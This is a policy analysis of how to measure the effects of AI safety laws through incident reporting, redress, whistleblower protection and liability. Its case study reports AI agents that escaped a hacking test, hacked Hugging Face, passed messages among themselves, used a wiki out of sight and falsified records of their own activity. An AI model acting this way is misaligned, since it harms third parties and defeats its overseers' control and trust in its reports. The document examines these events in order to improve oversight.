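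There is much less evidence that publishing safety information makes AI developers safer. OpenAI had published a safety framework long before July 2026, when its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One incident can't show that disclosure has no effect, since OpenAI might have been less careful without it. A company's support for disclosure also isn't good evidence that its conduct has changed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, said in August that the law should go further. According to one expert, stricter rules could also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

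A measure can also make disclosures worse if companies write for the score. A developer that wants points on a completeness index might add a paragraph on every topic without saying anything useful. SB 53 also gives developers a reason to make vague promises, because the state can enforce precise ones more easily. To discourage this, an evaluator could report what share of a framework's commitments are specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer has broken them.

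Changing the indicators makes it harder for companies to tailor their disclosures to the score, but it also makes trends harder to measure, as the transparency index shows. One compromise would be to keep a fixed core of perhaps 30 indicators for comparisons over time and replace the rest each year without announcing them in advance. Auditors could also check a random sample of each company's published claims against its internal records, so that a company couldn't improve its results just by writing more.

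## Counting and reporting AI incidents

Besides knowing what precautions companies take, the public needs to know how often AI systems hurt someone. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, and all four AI safety laws require companies to report some incidents to officials. The number of reports is only an indirect measure of whether a law works, because it depends on how many incidents companies notice and report as well as on how many occur. It can therefore rise while AI becomes safer.

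### From an event to a statistic

Suppose an AI agent that manages a hospital's appointments wrongly cancels 300 operations. For this to appear correctly in official figures, someone has to notice the cancellations and trace them to the agent rather than a clerk. The event has to meet a legal definition, such as serious harm to a person's health. The company that supplies the agent has to report it, and an official has to classify the report correctly and count it only once. If any step fails, the event is missing from the statistics, appears in the wrong category or is counted more than once.

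A law may prevent some incidents, make companies watch more closely for the rest, and penalise companies that don't report them. The hypothetical figures below show what can happen when a law does all three.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occur | 100 | 60 |
| Share that companies report | 20% | 60% |
| Reports the regulator receives | 20 | 36 |

Reports rise by 80% although incidents fall by 40%. An official who saw only the number of reports would conclude that the law had failed. Officials could also make the opposite mistake. If companies feared that regulators would use their reports against them, incidents could rise from 100 to 150 while the share reported fell from 20% to 10%. The regulator would then receive 15 reports instead of 20 and might conclude that the law was working.

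To correct the count, an evaluator has to estimate the share of incidents that companies report. One way is to collect incidents from independent sources, such as court files or security researchers, and check how many of them companies had reported to the regulator. If companies had reported 6 of 10 such incidents, the reporting share would be about 60%, and 36 reports would imply about 60 incidents. The estimated total will be too low if companies are more likely to report incidents that outsiders would have discovered anyway.

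### What companies must report, and how soon

The EU has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk. California and New York each have one rule, and both rules use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days | National authorities |
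| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms and, according to the Commission, serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
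| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | The new oversight office |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets out the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Like the other postponed high-risk rules, it won't apply until at least December 2027. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the reporting deadline varies with the type and severity of the incident. Deadlines also vary under the Code of Practice, which allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights or property.

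Early reports are often wrong, so follow-up reports matter. The Code requires a company to send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, submit a final report within 60 days after that, and analyse the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). California makes follow-up reports optional, so its statistics may permanently reflect what a company believed in the first two weeks.

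Some serious incidents may never enter the AI Act's figures because another law covers them. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes how the Commission plans to avoid duplicate reports on high-risk systems. Operators of essential services, such as energy and water, already have to report disruptions within 24 hours under a separate law, so they would report an incident under the AI Act only if it violated fundamental rights. A regional blackout caused by an AI system might therefore be missing from the AI Act's incident count, unless it violated fundamental rights, for example because the system cut power mainly to poor districts. An evaluator would need to combine the records from both laws to get a full count.

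The draft guidance also limits reports of rights violations to those that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale. A recruitment system that rejects thousands of people because of their ethnicity would qualify, but one that rejects a single applicant for that reason probably wouldn't.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best test of these rules so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had relaxed the usual safeguards for the test and tried to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents running on the models got around those controls, shared their discoveries with one another and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research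 model did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on July 9, also took part.

OpenAI was slow to recognize what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp how serious this was. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems around July 11. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day.

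Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face didn't yet know who was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21 that its models were behind the breach. European Commission officials said OpenAI had informed them before it went public, according to a report carried by Euronext. OpenAI published a full technical account in August, and California sued the company in November.

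### Did any law require OpenAI to report it?

It is unclear whether American state law required the break-in to be reported. New York's and Illinois's laws weren't in force yet, which left California's SB 53. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation that favours broader reporting duties, tested the break-in against SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four types of incident in the definition require death, injury or enormous damage, so they didn't apply.

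The fourth type is deception by a model. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three conditions.

| Condition | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around its controls | Possibly, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing |
| The test was not designed to bring out this behaviour | Probably, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and not inviting an attack on a real company |
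| The behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Doubtful, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

The evidence on the first condition later became stronger, when some of the agents turned out to have falsified records of their own activity. This supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism, that a company may have to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report, even though the report is meant to start that investigation.

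SB 53 also may not have covered the main model. LawAI's later analysis, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, says public data doesn't confirm that the unreleased model exceeded the law's computing threshold.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI isn't certain that the AI Act required it. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, but Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, no serious violation of rights is known, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, the agents could have copied any amount of data without causing a serious incident.

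The Commission has tried to close this gap. Under its guidelines, serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, contains a similar rule. Neither document binds a court, but LawAI finds the Commission's reading persuasive because the reporting duty is meant to inform regulators of dangers that only the companies can see.

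The other European problem is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the German think tank cep, that this exemption probably puts the break-in outside the reporting duty. LawAI replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. It adds that once one model brings an incident under the Act, the report must cover every model that played a significant part.

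LawAI has the better argument about this incident, because Küsters wrote before OpenAI's full account came out and considered only the unreleased model. But the gap is real, since an identical attack carried out entirely by unreleased models might not be reportable. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a laboratory test and affects real systems.

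### The incidents OpenAI didn't report

Two other incidents suggest how much an official count could miss. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages. LawAI says some of them tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that independent researchers had revealed the incident and that OpenAI had not formally reported it to the AI Office.

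OpenAI agents also took over a disused German wiki and used it as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI didn't formally report this incident either, and it may not have had to. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of posts fits neither the Code's category for security breaches nor its category for serious harm.

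Outsiders made all three incidents public before OpenAI did, so the incidents are a tiny independent sample of the kind described earlier. OpenAI formally reported one of them. If all three were reportable, the estimated reporting share would be 33%, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If only the Hugging Face break-in was reportable, OpenAI reported everything it had to. The AI Office can't calculate a reporting share until it decides what companies have to report.

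In September, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Regulators may learn more from these reports than from a formal notice, but OpenAI decides which cases to include, so a rise in the number of reports could mean more misbehaviour or more openness.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents happened and where the EU was affected. If companies had to answer these questions every year, the regulator could compare the figures over time.

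One way to increase reporting is to make it less risky for companies. Under the Code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further by protecting companies from sanctions when they report, as some aviation schemes do. This would probably increase reports, especially of near misses, but the count would jump when the protection began even if AI had become no more dangerous. Protection could also be unfair to victims if it covered reckless behaviour as well as honest mistakes.

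### Rates and severity

Even a complete count can mislead, because the number of incidents can rise while their rate relative to use falls, as in the earlier example of the Commission's 2021 indicators. The rate also depends on how an evaluator measures use, and two measures of use can produce opposite trends in the rate.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 60 | Up 50% |
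| Users | 100 million | 120 million | Up 20% |
| Hours of autonomous work by agents | 10 million | 40 million | Up 300% |
| Incidents per million users | 0.4 | 0.5 | Up 25% |
| Incidents per million hours of autonomous work | 4 | 1.5 | Down 63% |

In this hypothetical case, incidents per hour of autonomous work have fallen sharply, but incidents per user have risen because agents work so many more hours. The hourly rate is better for judging whether developers are building safer agents, and the rate per user is better for judging how much harm AI causes, although it leaves out people harmed by AI they don't use. For the worst accidents, the total matters most, because the public gains little from a falling rate if the number of disasters keeps rising.

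Developers and cloud companies hold most of the figures needed for these calculations. A developer knows how many people use its service and how long its agents run. Only the employer or hospital using the service may know how many decisions it made with the output. When anyone can download a model and run it privately, nobody knows how much people use it. The incident-reporting duties in the EU, California and New York don't require companies to supply usage figures, so a regulator would have to request them separately.

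Regulators also need to define what counts as one incident. About 1,200 agents were involved in the events at OpenAI, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which could be counted as one incident or 700. EU rules for banks deal with a similar problem by grouping technical failures that have the same root cause, and AI regulators could do the same.

Some incidents are far worse than others. Suppose there are 40 minor and 2 major incidents in one year, and 20 minor and 4 major ones in the next. The total falls by 43%, from 42 to 24. If each major incident counts as much as 10 minor ones, the weighted total stays at 60. If each counts as much as 100, the weighted total rises by 75%, from 240 to 420. The right weight depends on how people compare different harms, so no calculation can determine it. A regulator should therefore publish the number of incidents at each level of severity, so that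 readers can apply their own weights.

### How regulators count automated vehicle crashes

American road safety officials have already dealt with many of these problems. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars and advanced driver assistance. Under the 2025 version of its order, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag.

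The order's most useful feature is that nobody has to decide whether the software caused a crash before reporting it. The company must report any serious enough crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and investigators can work out the cause later. The 30-second window also means that a company can't avoid reporting a crash just because the software handed control back to the driver a second before the collision.

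The agency warns against using its raw totals to compare companies. Several companies may report the same crash. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so better monitoring can make its cars look more dangerous. The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles have travelled.

Researchers have to get the mileage from other sources. California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their mileage, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its own figures. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, Waymo researchers found far fewer injury crashes per mile than they estimated for human drivers in the same cities. They adjusted the human figures because police never hear about many ordinary crashes, while Waymo has to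 report even fairly minor ones. The company has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of the crash data in government records.

AI regulators could use observable events to trigger reporting. LawAI recommends changing SB 53 so that developers must report every autonomous cyberattack by a model, every case in which a model gets around its developer's controls and every theft of unreleased model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The World Health Organization uses a similar principle for the most dangerous diseases. A country must report a single case of smallpox without first showing that an epidemic is likely.

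These triggers would also produce enough events to reveal a trend, unlike a threshold of 50 casualties. But the count would rise as soon as the definition changed. To keep the figures comparable, California could classify each report under both the old and new definitions for the first few years.

### News reports and a common form

Databases built from news reports can cover incidents that no law requires anyone to report. The Commission relied on one of them, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, when it sorted 3,791 incidents for its first yearly review. The monitor has at least three separate entries on the Hugging Face break-in, so such figures need care.

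| Entry | What it describes | Harm listed |
|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2026 | The break-in | Economic or property, and reputational |
| July 28, 2026 | The same break-in, with access to four other platforms | The same, plus human or fundamental rights |
| August 19, 2026 | OpenAI's decision to pause development afterwards | "Other" |

Software writes the summaries and labels, and the OECD says they don't represent its official views. The July 21 entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), treats the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure, although LawAI says Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. The August entry, OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), is also labelled an incident, though it is mainly about a company's response to one. Counting the entries would give three incidents for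 one break-in.

Media attention can distort the trend too. Journalists wrote many stories about rogue agents after July 2026, so similar events were probably more likely to enter the database in August than in June. Incidents in countries with few reporters, or in languages the software handles badly, may never enter it. Mandatory reports should depend less on news coverage, and they can include causes and technical details that journalists don't know. However, they leave out incidents that fall below the legal threshold or that a company misses or hides.

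The OECD has also designed a common reporting framework to make records from different countries easier to combine. The framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria, including when an incident happened, how severe it was, whom it harmed, which AI system was involved and what the system was doing. Only a few are mandatory, so a regulator with little information can still file a usable record. A&O Shearman reports that the Commission intends to align its monitoring with the framework and the OECD's incident monitor.

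If Californian and European officials both used the framework, they could recognise two reports of the same break-in by comparing the dates, systems and victims. They could also separate incidents with released models from those with internal ones. But their thresholds for reporting could still differ. If Europe requires a report of every serious cyberattack by a model and California requires one only after an injury, Europe will record more incidents even if the same things happen in both places.

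| Source of data | What a regulator can validly infer | What it can't infer |
|---|---|---|
| Databases built from news reports | That a type of failure has happened and may need attention | How common it is, or whether a rise reflects more harm or more news coverage |
| Mandatory reports | The least number of reportable incidents and, if the reports are detailed, their causes | The true number or trend, unless it knows what share companies report |
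| Mandatory reports with independent checks and usage figures | Roughly how often reportable incidents happen and whether the rate is falling | Whether the law caused the change |

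## Measuring redress for people harmed

*Redress* means the ways a harmed person can complain, have a decision corrected or get compensation. An evaluator has to measure it separately from harm, because even a perfect count of AI incidents wouldn't show whether any of the victims got help. A law could halve the harm from AI and still leave the remaining victims without any redress.

### What a victim can ask for

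Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects a woman's mortgage application, and she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. She could ask the bank for its reasons, ask an employee to reconsider the decision, report the bank to a regulator or claim compensation for the extra interest. The government could also act against the bank on behalf of everyone the software wrongly rejected.

| Form of redress | In the EU | In California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
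|---|---|---|
| Explanation | AI Act, Article 86, for most high-risk uses | None |
| Human review | Data protection law, for fully automated decisions | None |
| Complaint to a regulator | AI Act, Article 85 | California lets the public report critical safety incidents |
| Compensation | Product liability rules and national law | None, though victims can sue under other laws |
| Public enforcement | Fines and orders from the AI Office and national authorities | Lawsuits by the attorney general |

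*Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026), a briefing for British politicians, points out that the EU, California and New York laws create no new way for individuals to sue. The laws may still help victims indirectly, since a company's risk assessments and incident reports could become evidence of negligence in an ordinary lawsuit. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California legislators traded away liability provisions in SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them.

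Under the AI Act's right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* (European Commission), the woman could ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses on the high-risk list, except critical infrastructure. The decision must affect her significantly, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 sets no deadline for the bank's answer and doesn't require the bank to change its decision.

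It isn't clear that anyone can use this right yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the EU has postponed until December 2027 three sections of the Act, including the one that defines which of these systems are high-risk. A bank could argue that until then its software isn't legally high-risk, so it owes nobody an explanation. According to an essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right will probably have a limited effect in any case, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already contains a similar one.

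The GDPR also gives people a right to human review of important decisions that a computer makes alone. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it doesn't entitle the woman to have a person look at her case again.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone report a suspected breach of the Act to the authorities. Complainants need no personal stake, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. The text of the article, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, requires authorities to take complaints "into account" in their inspection work but doesn't guarantee a decision or a remedy. The GDPR is stronger because it lets complainants take a data protection authority to court if the authority ignores their complaint for three months.

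Article 85 of the AI Act offers little redress because, according to Recital 170 in the Act's preamble, EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people whom AI harms. Researchers could test that claim, but the Act's review clause does not specifically require the European Commission to do so.

### Who can claim compensation

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make compensation easier to get. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, and that the system's output had caused the harm, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the output. The company would then have had to disprove that link. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

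The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so a victim needs to prove that an AI system was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

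However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data not used for work. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system could claim, but the woman with the expensive mortgage couldn't, because her loss is purely financial. Neither could a job applicant whose only complaint was discrimination. The withdrawn proposal would have helped the woman and the job applicant wherever national law allowed a claim.

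Miller and colleagues think the burden of proving cause will prevent most claimants from getting compensation, even under the new directive. That may be too pessimistic for physical injuries, given the presumptions, but no court has yet had the chance to apply them to a new AI product. Their pessimism is easier to defend for financial loss and discrimination.

### Following a claim to its end

A victim has to get through several stages to obtain a remedy, and an evaluator can measure each of them.

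| Stage | Possible indicator | Where the figure could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that AI was involved | Share of affected people who know | A survey of people who received decisions |
| Finding a forum | Share of complaints that reach an authority able to act on them | Authorities' records |
| Obtaining evidence | Share of requests that get a usable answer, and the median wait | Test requests and court files |
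| Proving cause | Share of claims that fail only because the victim can't prove cause | A sample of judgments |
| Receiving a remedy | Share of harmed people who get one, and how much of their loss it covers | Case records, compared with an estimate of total harm |

Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to identify themselves as AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This doesn't help the mortgage applicant, who never spoke to a chatbot. The AI Act also requires that people be told when a high-risk system helped to decide their case, but that rule has been postponed.

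If she does find out, she has to work out where to complain. The AI Office takes complaints through the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but only about systems that the office alone supervises. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that these systems include AI built into the largest online platforms, such as YouTube and TikTok. A complaint about a bank belongs with a national authority. The AI Office may forward a misdirected complaint if the complainant agrees.

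The form excludes complaints that a developer of general-purpose models has broken its duties, including the duty to reduce systemic risks. Those complaints have a separate channel, but only companies that build products on the models can use it. A member of the public who thinks a frontier developer is neglecting its safety duties therefore cannot use either the form or the separate channel.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge a decision if they don't know why a company made it. Getting an explanation can take years. In one Austrian case, a phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. A court upheld her right to an explanation in 2019, but she was still in litigation over what the credit agency had to tell her when the EU's highest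 court ruled in February 2025. An indicator that counted only whether she got an explanation would miss this delay.

Proving causation can be impossible even when the software is plainly at fault. Suppose a bank would properly have rejected 70 of every 100 similar applicants, and faulty software raises that to 90. The fault has harmed 20 people, but if nobody can tell which 20, each rejected applicant has only a 22% chance of being one of them. If a court requires each applicant to prove that the fault more likely than not caused their rejection, all 90 would lose. An evaluator who counted successful claims would then conclude that the bank had harmed nobody.

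### Sixty remedies for 10,000 people

Losses at each stage multiply. Suppose AI systems wrongly reject 10,000 people, and 30% of them, or 3,000, learn that AI was involved. If 10% of those people complain, the authority receives 300 complaints, and if 20% of the complaints succeed, 60 people get a remedy. The authority would report a 20% success rate, although only 0.6% of the people harmed got a remedy.

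The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a new rule requires companies to tell people about the AI and how to complain. Now 60% learn about the AI, and 20% of those complain, so the authority receives 1,200 complaints. Many of the extra complaints are weak, and the success rate drops to 15%, but 180 people get a remedy, three times as many as before. A legislator who looked only at the success rate would think redress had become worse.

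The 10,000 is hard to estimate because authorities know how many people complained, but not how many had reason to. One method is to take a random sample of decisions and have experts make them again by hand. If they find that 100 of 5,000 sampled rejections were wrong, the error rate is about 2%, and a bank that rejected 500,000 people has probably wronged about 10,000. This is expensive, and the experts make mistakes too, but it doesn't depend on victims coming forward.

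### What complaint figures can hide

Nobody has published comparable figures on complaints under Article 85. The GDPR has a longer record. In its 2024 review of that law, the Commission said data protection authorities receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, in a union of about 450 million people. The privacy group noyb calculated from official figures for 2018 to 2023 that 1.3% of the authorities' cases ended in a fine.

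The 1.3% doesn't measure how often victims obtain redress, because a company may correct someone's record once the authority contacts it, without being fined. The Commission counted more than 20,000 complaints that ended in an amicable settlement. Fines also go to the state, so a fine may leave the complainant no better off. Calculating how often the GDPR provides redress would require authorities to record what each complainant asked for and received.

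A low number of complaints can mean little harm, or it can mean that victims don't know they were harmed, can't find the right office or don't expect complaining to help. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency measured how often people report discrimination by surveying more than 25,000 people from immigrant and ethnic minority backgrounds in 2015 and 2016. Of those who had felt discriminated against because of their background, only 12% had reported the most recent incident or complained about it. The most common reason for not reporting was the belief that nothing would change. The reporting rate could be even lower for harm caused by AI, because rejected applicants often don't know that the software treated other people differently.

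Complaining can also be risky. The AI Office's complaint form isn't anonymous, and neither is its channel for companies that build on other developers' models. PPC Land notes that when one of these companies complains about a developer, the developer can see the file, so a small firm has to identify itself to a supplier it may depend on. If that channel receives three complaints in a year, the number might reflect those firms' bargaining power more than how well developers behave.

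Few complaints can mean that there is little harm or that people have trouble complaining. An evaluator can tell which by comparing complaints with an independent estimate of harm, or by filing test complaints, as staff of New York's Comptroller did by calling the city's hotline. More complaints aren't always better. For a 2024 report, the Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed staff at data protection authorities across the EU and found that many authorities were short of resources. Complaints took up time they could have spent on their own investigations, which may help far more people at once.

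### California's case against OpenAI

Governments can act even if no victim complains. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

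California wants court orders to change how OpenAI works. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up related profits, and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm.

The penalty would be a poor measure of the harm because it depends on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control over AI agents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If it instead counted each of a million Californians who read a misleading statement, the defendants would owe $5 billion for the same conduct.

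The money also might not reach the victims. Civil penalties go to public funds, and restitution under California's unfair competition law returns only what a defendant took from people. OpenAI's agents gained access to five customer datasets at Hugging Face. The case could protect the owners of those datasets from future attacks, but they might have to bring their own claims to get any compensation.

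A victory for the state would establish that OpenAI broke California law. It would be weak evidence that SB 53 works, since the complaint relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws that are much older and apply to businesses of all kinds. A defeat wouldn't prove that OpenAI's testing was safe, because the court might decide that nuisance law doesn't fit this kind of danger. If the parties settle, the court may never decide either question. To find out whether the case made testing safer, someone would have to compare how many agents escape from OpenAI's tests per million hours of running time before and after any court order.

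The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all of them. These are one side's allegations, but if they are true, an official with a subpoena learned of at least about three times as many incidents as the public did.

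Other public cases concern more familiar injuries. Boone reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to hurt themselves or others. Many of the victims in those cases are identifiable, so it would be easier to tell whether the cases helped them.

The EU's AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". A year without fines could mean that these private talks solved the problems or that nobody enforced the rules. The office could show which by publishing how many dialogues it held and what companies changed as a result.

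### Whistleblowers

Victims and prosecutors often need evidence that only a company's employees have. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates.

The main criticism is that the law protects too few people. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not protect contractors, or engineers on other teams who discover a danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has defended the law as a whole. He calls it "meaningful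 and impactful" in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and says the aim was a bill that the governor would sign.

A better reply to the specific criticism is that California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities. That would cover an engineer who discovers that the company has filed a false report. It may not cover one who discovers a dangerous model that breaks no rule, which could easily happen because SB 53 imposes so few rules.

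The EU accepts reports from a wider group of people. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) says that contractors, shareholders and managers, as well as employees, can use the AI Office's channel and remain anonymous. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It normally gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond, so an evaluator could check how often they meet those deadlines.

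A company might have no whistleblower reports because it is safe or because its staff are afraid to report. An anonymous survey could ask employees whether they had seen a serious danger in the past year, whether they had reported it, and what happened to them afterwards.

### When the harm is too small or too large

Individual claims work badly when a system does a little harm to many people. If an AI shopping assistant overcharges 10 million customers by €5 each, the total loss is €50 million, but hardly anyone will spend a day recovering €5. The EU lets approved consumer groups sue on behalf of everyone affected, including for breaches of the AI Act. For this kind of harm, the share of the total loss that customers recover would be a better indicator than the number of claims.

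Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows that people can win their individual cases while a faulty system stays in place. From 2015, the government used a crude automated calculation, much simpler than modern AI, to claim that welfare recipients owed it money. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled against such debts from 2017, but the government neither appealed those rulings nor stopped using the method on other people. It didn't concede that the method was unlawful until 2019, in a test case about one woman's debt, and then agreed to repay A$721 million to about 373,000 people. An evaluator looking at tribunal results in 2018 would have seen people winning their appeals while the government continued to use the same method against others.

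If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, compensation can't bring back the dead, and the survivors may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. The developer may also be unable to pay. Liability for such catastrophes is therefore mainly meant to give companies a financial reason to prevent them.

That incentive is too weak if the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $500 million a year would be worth its cost to society, but a company that cared only about its own losses wouldn't buy it.

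The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A developer would then pay for its near misses while it still had the money. But a court would have to estimate how close an accident came to disaster, and nobody can yet do that reliably for AI.

Another option is compulsory insurance. American nuclear plants must carry it, and their operators must also contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's cover. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion. For AI, an evaluator could compare each developer's cover with the damage in a plausible disaster, and check whether insurers charge less to developers with better safeguards. If premiums don't depend on safety records, the insurance may compensate some victims but gives developers little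 reason to become safer.

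## Telling whether the law caused the change

If AI incidents fall after a safety law takes effect, an evaluator still has to estimate the counterfactual, or how many incidents would have happened without the law. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* calls this the most demanding part of reviewing a rule after the fact. Coglianese advises evaluators to imitate laboratory experiments, in which a researcher treats one group, leaves a similar group untreated and compares the two. Regulators can rarely run such an experiment, but they can sometimes find or create a group that a law doesn't affect.

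### Choosing whom to inspect at random

A regulator comes closest to running a laboratory experiment when it chooses whom to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Inspections reduced injury rates by an estimated 9.4%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 18%. The study found no evidence that inspections eliminated jobs, reduced sales or put firms out of business.

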